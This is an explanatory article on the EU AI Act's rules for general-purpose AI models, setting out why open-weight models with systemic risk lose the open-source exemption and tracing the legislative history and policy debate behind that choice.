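# Why the EU Gives Open-Weight AI Models with Systemic Risk No Exemption

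## What the EU asks of general-purpose AI models, and what openness normally excuses

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, like every EU regulation, binds companies directly in all member states without needing national laws to implement it. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models underlying those products, and it sets lighter rules for some developers who publish their models openly. Those lighter rules stop applying once a model counts as having "systemic risk". The developer of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) then has the same duties as a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and offers it only as a service.

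A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of these steps used to train it. Chapter V does not cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training compute is above that threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Chapter V and has announced that it will follow the guidelines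 when it does.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market, and treats the developer as the provider, whoever runs the repository. The developer's location doesn't matter. A developer that releases a model only outside the EU can still become its provider if another company builds the model into a product sold in the EU. The developer can avoid this only by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider.

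### The two tiers

Article 53(1), in the text that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- (a) keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
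- (b) give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the reservations by which rights holders opt out of text and data mining;
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

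Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they place a model on the EU market. This gives the regulator someone to contact in the EU when a developer has no office there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers to the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

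The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 52 their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that a model will meet it, which can be well before training ends. Article 55 then sets four duties that come on top of those in Articles 53 and 54:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
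- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers in both tiers can use the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance another way and, according to the European Commission, may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

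Two definitions in Article 3 decide which models belong in the upper tier. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission treats this as a moving standard, not a fixed level of ability. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that rely on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, offensive cyber operations and loss of human control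 over AI.

A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

Neither definition distinguishes between models offered for download and models offered as a service. The closest wording is "reach", which free distribution can give a model, but so can a popular chatbot, and reach matters here only for risks that arise from high-impact capabilities. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A model's capabilities therefore determine its tier, and openness changes the provider's obligations only in the lower tier.

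### What the open-source exemption removes, and what it leaves

The open-source exemption lifts only three duties. Article 53(2) lifts duties (a) and (b), which are to keep technical documentation and to provide information to companies building on the model. Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint an EU representative.

Developers of open models still need a written copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. As the European Commission points out, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. Developers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3). A start-up outside the EU that publishes a modest open model can thus skip the technical file and the representative, but not these duties.

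Models with systemic risk get no open-source exception for two legally separate reasons that are easily confused. Articles 53 and 54 contain such an exception but withdraw it for these models, in the last sentence of Article 53(2) and an "unless" clause in Article 54(6). Article 55 and the notification duty in Article 52 never contained one.

If lawmakers deleted the last sentence of Article 53(2) and the "unless" clause of Article 54(6), the provider of an open model with systemic risk would no longer have to draw up technical documentation or appoint a representative. It would still have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Removing those duties would take new exceptions in Articles 52 and 55. "Losing the exemption" therefore fairly describes why the documentation and representative requirements apply, but the heavier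 obligations come from the systemic-risk classification alone.

| Model | Technical documentation, information for builders, EU representative* | Copyright policy, training-data summary | Notification and Article 55 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without systemic risk | Excused | Required | Do not apply |
| Open, with systemic risk | Required (relief withdrawn) | Required | Required (no exception ever existed) |
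| Closed, with systemic risk | Required | Required | Required |

*\*The representative is a duty only for providers established outside the EU. "Open" here means that the model meets the conditions of Articles 53(2) and 54(6).*

### Open weights and open-source licences

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence permits afterwards, so it is not automatically open-source in the sense of the Act. The exemption also requires a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of those four rights is missing, the European Commission treats the provider as an ordinary one with all the ordinary duties. A licence therefore fails if it limits use to research, bans redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. Once a model has systemic risk, the exemption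 is no longer available, so the licence does not affect the provider's duties under Chapter V. Providers with fully permissive and restrictive licences then have the same duties, but the change is larger for the permissive provider, which loses its exemption as well as gaining the systemic-risk duties.

For models without systemic risk, the licence terms can determine whether the open-source exemptions apply. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on comparable terms. The European Commission also accepts safety-oriented limits on use if they are proportionate, rest on objective criteria and do not single out particular groups of users. Developers may verify who is downloading a model, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

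The provider must also publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. This information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it into a product. A model can qualify even if its training data stays private.

The exemption is also unavailable if the provider charges for access, use, modification or distribution. The European Commission interprets this condition broadly. It considers a model monetised if academic use is free but commercial use is paid, if users must buy support, or if the provider hosts the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements. A provider can sell optional services, including a premium version with extra features, and keep the exemption as long as the open model remains freely usable without them.

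### When the duties apply

The duties in Chapter V have been binding since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. It still expected, for instance, that a provider training a model with systemic risk on that date for later release in the EU would notify it within two weeks.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough. The Office has already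 used its power to demand information, sending its first requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, as GRIP reported in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whether open or closed, longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a version the same provider later fine-tunes from an older model should keep the 2027 date. Providers of these older models also do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

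In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, six days before enforcement began. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55. The list of changes in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, skips from Article 50 to Article 56 and does not include the start date for Chapter V or the 2027 deadline for older models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks amended passages, shows none. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports no suspension or delay of the duties for general-purpose models.

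Some neighbouring provisions did change. The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented, used to assess whether a code of practice was adequate. The Commission now does this, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. Lawmakers also reworded Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk.

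## How lawmakers came to exclude the most capable open models

Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools but not general-purpose models. This distinction goes back to the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, which gave no exemption to general-purpose models of any size. The Council's position, from six months earlier, also covered open models, so neither institution entered the final negotiations with a text that exempted them. Negotiators added the relief for smaller open models late and did not extend it to models with systemic risk.

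### From no rules for models to rules for open ones too

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated AI systems according to their use and had no category for general-purpose AI. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, later cited this omission as a reason not to add one. Open-source developers had little need for an exemption at this stage. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 joint paper by EleutherAI and five other open-source organisations, pointed out that the draft covered a model only once somebody built it into a high-risk system.

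The member states changed this in 2022. In May the French government, which then chaired the Council, proposed a definition of general-purpose systems. It covered systems put on the market "including in the form of open source software", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The position that ministers adopted that December, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), uses nearly the same phrase, "including as open source software".

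Under Article 4b of that text, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would first adapt those requirements within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers also had to keep technical documentation for ten years and share information with companies building high-risk products on their systems.

Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of misuse, it had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent more. A developer whose weights are already on other people's machines can do far less about misuse than a company that runs its own service and can block the user concerned. The article's only allowance for this difference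 was the word "proportionate".

BusinessEurope warned that the indirect effect on open source was unknown and asked for an impact assessment. A week after the ministers' vote, the non-profit Creative Commons called for a "tailored approach" to general-purpose AI and to the sharing of open-source tools (*As European Council adopts AI Act position questions remain on GPAI*, 2022).

### The Parliament's Article 28b

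In May 2023, two committees of the Parliament went further and proposed duties for the models themselves, regardless of which products used them. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

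The Parliament's term was "foundation model", meaning a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. There was no compute threshold. Article 28b, which Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* reproduces at length, required the provider of any such model to do the following:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
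- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks for bias and for the suitability of sources;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them with the help of independent experts;
- reduce energy use and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
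- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

Article 28b(1) applied whether a provider offered its model as a service or "under free and open source licences". Article 2(5e) exempted open-source AI components from most of the Act, but the exemption did "not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3."

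The Parliament gave its reasons in recital 60g (recitals are the numbered, non-binding paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain it). They included uncertainty about how foundation models would evolve, their complexity and unexpected impact, and the "power imbalance" between model developers and the companies depending on them. The last reason applies more to developers that sell access to closed models than to those that publish their weights, because a company with the weights can inspect and alter the model itself. The recital did not discuss open models separately.

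Other recitals, by contrast, favored open-source developers. Under recital 12b, putting open-source components on a public repository would not count as placing them on the market, and under recital 12c, their developers would have no obligations to the companies that used them. But the binding articles excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption, so developers of open foundation models could not safely rely on either recital.

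### What open-source developers asked for

Six organizations signed the joint paper: EleutherAI, a research lab that began as a group of volunteers; GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open code and models; LAION, which publishes training datasets; and the advocacy groups Creative Commons and Open Future. They counted several hundred open models that met the Parliament's definition, and their objections to Article 28b were mostly practical. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and dedicated staff. Volunteers often train models on borrowed computers, so only the computers' owner can measure the energy used. It was also unclear who would keep a project's documents for ten years if the project was not a legal entity, as EleutherAI was not for nearly three years.

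The EleutherAI paper proposed two tiers of duties. All foundation models on the market would have to meet baseline requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Stricter duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that reached "a particular threshold meriting additional scrutiny", which the AI Office would set and periodically review. The paper did not ask for an exception for open models above that threshold.

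Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, proposed amendments that would have divided models by use. Article 28b would have applied only to models intended for high-risk AI systems. Developers of other open models on the market would have had to make their best efforts to follow general principles, and sharing a model openly would have counted as placing it on the market only if done in the course of a commercial activity. A very capable open model released for research could therefore have stayed outside Article 28b.

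| Request | Made by | Outcome in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | EleutherAI and co-signatories | A recital describes the term; the list of definitions omits it |
| Keep public repositories and collaborative development outside the Act | Both | Largely granted for tools and other components, but not for general-purpose models |
| An AI Office that includes open-source developers in its work | EleutherAI and co-signatories | Granted in part: an advisory forum has seats for start-ups, civil society and academia |
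| Extend the research exclusion to models | Stability AI | Granted |
| Let the research exclusion cover limited real-world testing | EleutherAI and co-signatories | Refused in Article 2(8) |
| Baseline duties for all models, more above an adjustable threshold | EleutherAI and co-signatories | Granted in structure, with different duties in each tier |
| Apply model duties only where the intended use is high-risk | Stability AI | Refused |
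| Replace "state of the art" methods with widely available ones | Stability AI | Refused for evaluations of models with systemic risk |

The final Act is more lenient on smaller models than the joint paper. The signatories had accepted documentation, data governance and risk assessment as a baseline for every foundation model. The Act exempts qualifying open models from the documentation and requires a risk assessment only from models with systemic risk. For the largest models, lawmakers adopted the idea of a threshold, but the duties above it differ from the remaining duties in Article 28b. For instance, lawmakers replaced energy reduction and quality management with incident reporting and the mitigation of systemic risks.

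### The dispute over regulating models at all

The Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final wording of most EU laws behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues. The first on the AI Act was on 14 June 2023, right after the Parliament's vote. The following month, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note for member states, listed foundation models and general-purpose AI among the "higher-level issues" still to be resolved. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that by 24 October negotiators had made progress on them and hoped to finish on 6 December.

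A tiered approach, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable, was a compromise between the Parliament's uniform rules and no rules. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected even this compromise in a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured self-regulation. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that statutory rules no longer looked able to win a qualified majority in the Council, the weighted majority of member states needed to approve the law. The three governments' proposal met with rejection in the Parliament, and a meeting of the Parliament's negotiators planned for 20 November did not take place. The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, said only that it would continue its "efforts to reach an agreement".

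The three governments wanted self-regulation for model makers in general, so the dispute was not mainly about openness, though it did involve companies that published models. Reuters reporters Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo described the push as an apparent effort to support local start-ups, and named Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany as European open-source companies that had criticised the EU's plans.

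The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that documenting a model's biases under self-regulation would not reduce them. It preferred the Parliament's mandatory documentation requirements, which covered much more than the model cards (short descriptive sheets) developers already published. The Mozilla Foundation, a supporter of open-source software, also distrusted voluntary commitments. But in *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* it called for a compromise that set a baseline of due diligence without shutting out "valuable open source projects".

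### The December deal

The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended in a political agreement on 8 December. Two elements of the eventual rule became public during the talks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* relays reports that negotiators agreed after the first day to sort models by the computing power used to train them, and to require risk assessments and cybersecurity standards for "systemic" ones. The next morning, in Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023), Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo described a leaked compromise under which the Act would not apply to free and open-source licences except, for example, in high-risk or already banned uses.

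The agreement combined the two by limiting the exemption where the systemic tier began. That step is hard to date more exactly because Reuters gave only examples of the exceptions to the exemption, so the leaked document may already have contained the one for systemic risk. Soon after the agreement, the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, expected "no blanket exemption for open-source AI models" but thought certain benefits might remain.

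Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, attributed the tier above 10^25 FLOP to opposition from France, Germany and Italy. That opposition plausibly explains why smaller models avoided the heavier duties, although the open-source organisations had proposed a threshold months before the three governments intervened. It does not explain why negotiators gave large open models no relief.

Open-source advocates reacted cautiously. Creative Commons called the deal "promising relative to the recent Parliament text" in *On openness copyright EU AI Act final version appears to include promising* (2023), but was still waiting for the details. In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), its co-signatory Open Future described the text as a mix of the Council's and the Parliament's versions. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker welcomed the agreement as a whole but criticised its treatment of open source in *Statement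 on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023).

### Who proposed the exclusion, and on what grounds

Officials turned the political deal into legal text over the following weeks, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi leaked that text in January 2024. The Decoder's *Leaked EU AI Act has good news for open-source AI in Europe* describes the text as good news because it exempted open-source tools and components, though not foundation models. A draft dated 21 January, which the law firm Schönherr published as *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), contains two passages on the exclusion.

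Recital 60f relieved providers of open models from transparency requirements unless the model presented a systemic risk, in which case its openness "should not be considered a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the Act. That sentence gives no reason for including these models. Recital 60o came closer to giving one when it said that the necessary compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open release. But it used this to explain why notifying the regulator early was especially important for models that a developer planned to release openly, and did not connect it to the loss of the exemption.

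Both passages remain in the final Act as recitals 104 and 112, with only minor changes of wording. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) recounts that the member states' ambassadors approved the text and the Parliament then approved it on 13 March 2024.

The January draft labels the origin of many of its provisions. Both recitals are labelled "GSC", the usual abbreviation for the General Secretariat of the Council, the Council's administrative staff. The label is weak evidence about who wanted the exclusion, because nearly all the draft's recitals on general-purpose models have it, including those on copyright, and the staff who write down a compromise may not have proposed it.

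Article 2(5e) of the Parliament's earlier text already had the structure of the final rule. It exempted open source, then withdrew the exemption for foundation models. Replacing "foundation models" with models that have systemic risk gives roughly the final rule. The Parliament is therefore the most likely source of this structure, but the Council's position also covered open models, and its negotiators may have wanted the same limit.

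The negotiating positions, the January draft and the press coverage of the final talks do not show who proposed denying the exemption to models with systemic risk, or whether anyone argued for exempting all open models. They also do not show whether negotiators considered a separate threshold for models whose weights anyone could download.

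## Why openness excuses documentation but not risk

Lawmakers left only a short written justification for excluding models with systemic risk, in recitals 102 to 104 of the Act. The Commission restated it in paragraph 74 of its July 2025 guidelines. Most of the text explains why open models deserve relief, and little more than a clause covers the exclusion. Readers have to fill in the missing steps of the argument from elsewhere in the two documents, and a few from common sense.

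### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The documentation duties exist to inform people. Companies that build on a model need to understand it, and authorities need to be able to check it.
2. A model released under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, already offers a high level of transparency. It can also contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.
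3. Where publication already achieves the purpose of a duty, and brings benefits worth encouraging, the law can lift that duty.
4. The law can therefore lift the documentation duties for open models.
5. The systemic-risk duties have a different purpose, which is to find and reduce harm.
6. Publishing a model's weights neither tests the model nor lowers its capabilities.
7. Publication therefore does not achieve the purpose of the systemic-risk duties, and openness is no ground for lifting them.

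Step 1 comes from recital 101 in the text that the Council of the EU published, and step 2 from recital 102. The European Commission links them in paragraph 74 of its guidelines, where it gives innovation and transparency as the two reasons for the exemption and adds that transparency justifies relief "specifically from the transparency related obligations". Step 5 comes from paragraph 5 of the same guidelines, where the Commission describes the extra obligations as "aimed at assessing and mitigating those risks".

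Steps 3 and 6 are not written down anywhere, but recital 104's treatment of copyright is good evidence for step 3. Lawmakers kept the two duties that cover what an open release might not reveal, so they granted relief only to the extent that publication informs people. The second half of step 6 is hard to dispute, since a model can do the same things whether its weights are public or private. The first half is more contentious, because publication lets other people test the model.

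The two reasons in step 2 are distinct. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and documentation in full but charges commercial users. The public can learn as much about this model as about a free one, yet the developer loses the exemption under recital 103. Transparency alone is therefore not enough to qualify for the exemption, because lawmakers also wanted the wider benefits of giving a model away.

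Researchers and start-ups still benefit from open models that pose systemic risk, and if anything they gain more from a very capable model than from a weak one. The exclusion therefore also depends on a judgement that potential harm outweighs the benefit to innovation. Recital 97 comes closest to stating this judgement when it says that, because of their "potential significantly negative effects", models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence denies these models a separate exemption, for developers that use their own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This second exemption mostly matters to companies that keep their weights private.

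### What "a sufficient reason" leaves open

According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a provider from its obligations. This is compatible with the view that openness sometimes makes a model safer, just as a factory's good safety record can inform an inspector without excusing the factory from inspection.

An open licence doesn't exempt a provider from the systemic-risk duties, but the provider can use the effects of openness as evidence when it carries them out. For example, if outside researchers found flaws in an earlier version and the provider fixed them, that belongs in the risk assessment. The European Commission's guidelines take this approach to safety measures in general. The Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk tier, but it lets the provider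 count them towards its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55. The guidelines don't mention openness at that point, so applying the approach to it is an inference.

Lawmakers have since made a similar allowance elsewhere in the Act. In July 2026 they banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take reasonable corrective measures. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists "open-source releases" among the circumstances that affect what is reasonable. The ban applies to AI systems and does not govern Article 55, but it is an example of openness changing what a provider has to do without removing the duty.

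Recital 104's modest claim that openness is not always enough also makes the exclusion harder to defend, because it doesn't imply that openness is never enough. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) nevertheless withdraw the relief from every model with systemic risk, however much its developer has disclosed. A rule allowing the AI Office to waive the paperwork for an exceptionally well-documented open model would fit the recital equally well.

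The case for a flat rule needs another premise, and the most plausible one is practical. To decide whether a model deserved a waiver, the AI Office would have to see how the developer trained and tested it, so the developer would end up submitting much of the documentation it wanted to avoid providing. This argument works well for the technical file but has little bearing on the duty to appoint an EU representative.

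This argument does not depend on the claim that open release is more dangerous than closed deployment. That claim would need other support, such as recital 110's reference to release strategies or the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

### Why the documentation duties return

The seven steps explain why the provider of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, but not why the provider must also produce the technical documentation. If publication makes a small model transparent, it should make a large one equally transparent, so both providers should have the same claim to an exemption from the documentation requirement.

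One possible reason the open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk is that their documentation must include information nobody can get from the weights. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page, Section 1 applies to all providers who must supply the documentation, and Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. The last column of the table below compares these lists with what a developer must publish to qualify for the exemption.

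| What Annex XI requires | Section | Public after a qualifying open release? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, input and output formats, licence, release date, usage policy | 1 | Mostly |
| Architecture and number of parameters | 1 | Yes |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a product | 1 | Yes |
| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them | 1 | Not necessarily |
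| Origin, selection and filtering of the data | 1 | Only in outline, through the training-data summary |
| Training compute, training time and energy use | 1 | Not necessarily |
| Evaluation methods, criteria and results | 2 | Not necessarily |
| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | 2 | Not necessarily |
| How the software components fit together, where applicable | 2 | In part |

The answer is convincing for Section 2. Anyone with the weights can run new tests on the model, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran before release, what went wrong, or what the developer changed as a result. To find out whether a developer released a model despite alarming results, a regulator needs the developer's records.

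However, Section 2 never applied to smaller models, so it cannot explain why lawmakers withdrew relief from Section 1. A small model's weights reveal as little about its training data, methods and compute as a large model's do. In their 2023 joint paper, EleutherAI and its co-signatories themselves pointed out that these details "are not immediately apparent from inspecting the final AI system" and that documentation therefore matters more.

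Recital 102 is therefore generous to small open models. Its wording, that they "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency", reads more like a decision to treat them as transparent than a finding that they are. In both tiers, publication leaves out much of what Section 1 requires. The best explanation for the different treatment is that lawmakers accepted this gap for models without systemic risk, where the missing details matter less, but not where the possible harm was greater.

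The AI Office has uses for those details in the upper tier. For example, it needs a model's training compute to check the classification. The European Commission notes that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The weights give only the parameter count. Information on how the developer filtered its data can also help the Office judge what dangerous knowledge a model may have learned. The required detail also varies by model, because Annex XI asks for information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

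This explanation is weaker for the information owed to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what they must receive, and a qualifying open release already makes nearly all of it public, including the architecture, formats, licence, usage policy and technical means of integration. The duty mainly adds information on the type, origin and filtering of the training data. The provider must already document this for Annex XI, so the duty adds little work, but it also achieves little. Neither the recitals nor paragraph 74 gives a separate reason for it.

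The duty to appoint an EU representative is different, because exempting open models from it is harder to justify than withdrawing the exemption when they pose systemic risk. Recital 104 provides for exceptions from "transparency-related requirements", and appointing a representative is not obviously such a requirement. The exemption makes some sense because the representative checks the technical documentation, which small open models don't need. Once a provider has to document its model, evaluate it and report incidents, the AI Office again has good reason to want someone in the EU who can answer for the provider.

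### Outside scrutiny

The most direct objection to the argument is to step 6. Publishing weights allows anyone to test the model, even though it is not itself a test. Outsiders may find problems that the developer missed or preferred not to mention.

The joint paper from EleutherAI and its co-signatories gives the example of Lensa, an app that turns personal photos into illustrations and that produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on the public dataset LAION-5B. A reporter used a free search tool to find specific images in the dataset that encouraged this behaviour. If the model and its data had been private, the reporter could have described the biased pictures but not traced them to their source.

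But the reporter succeeded because the training data was open, and the open-source exemption does not require that. Outside scrutiny also has limits that the systemic-risk duties are meant to address. Much of it happens after release, and volunteers choose what to examine. They have no duty to test for the most serious dangers or to tell the AI Office what they find. Article 55 makes one identifiable provider responsible for all of this. The joint paper's signatories acknowledged that openness and transparency were not "sufficient alone" to ensure good outcomes, which is close to the wording lawmakers later chose for recital 104.

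A newer version of the objection is that open-weight models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos, who heads the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

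One recent finding supports Papadatos. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before the corrected version reaches users, and until it does, public knowledge of the flaw can help attackers. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *Open-weight models* page that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

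Even if Delangue is right, his argument supports releasing capable open models, which the Act does not forbid, more than it supports releasing them untested. Outside scrutiny and defensive use are reasons to expect that some open models will do well in a risk assessment, and the provider can cite both reasons in that assessment.

### Marginal risk

A second objection is that regulators should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. If a terrorist could get the same help from a search engine or a model already on the market, a new open model has not made the world more dangerous.

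Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed assessing, for each type of misuse, what attackers could already do and what defences existed before asking what an open model would add. They applied this to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, reached a similar view in its report on models with widely available weights. It recommended that the government not restrict such models at that point, but gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

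Both works date from when models were much weaker. They also addressed a different question from the EU's. The NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, while Article 55 requires providers to test models and reduce their risks. A government could follow the NTIA's advice and still want the evaluations, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

The objection is strongest if closed models of similar ability are already available when an open model comes out. Epoch AI has measured how often that is so. Its main yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In an analysis of 29 May 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag in four steps:

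1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It compared that model with every earlier record holder, open or closed. To allow for uncertainty, it drew repeated random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the scores each time.
3. It treated the open model as having caught up with a record holder if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. It then looked for the most recent date on which the open model had caught up with the record holder of that day.
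4. It counted the days since that date and averaged the result over the whole period.

The average lag was four months. The score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, or about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

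The 5% test is lenient, since an open model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models.

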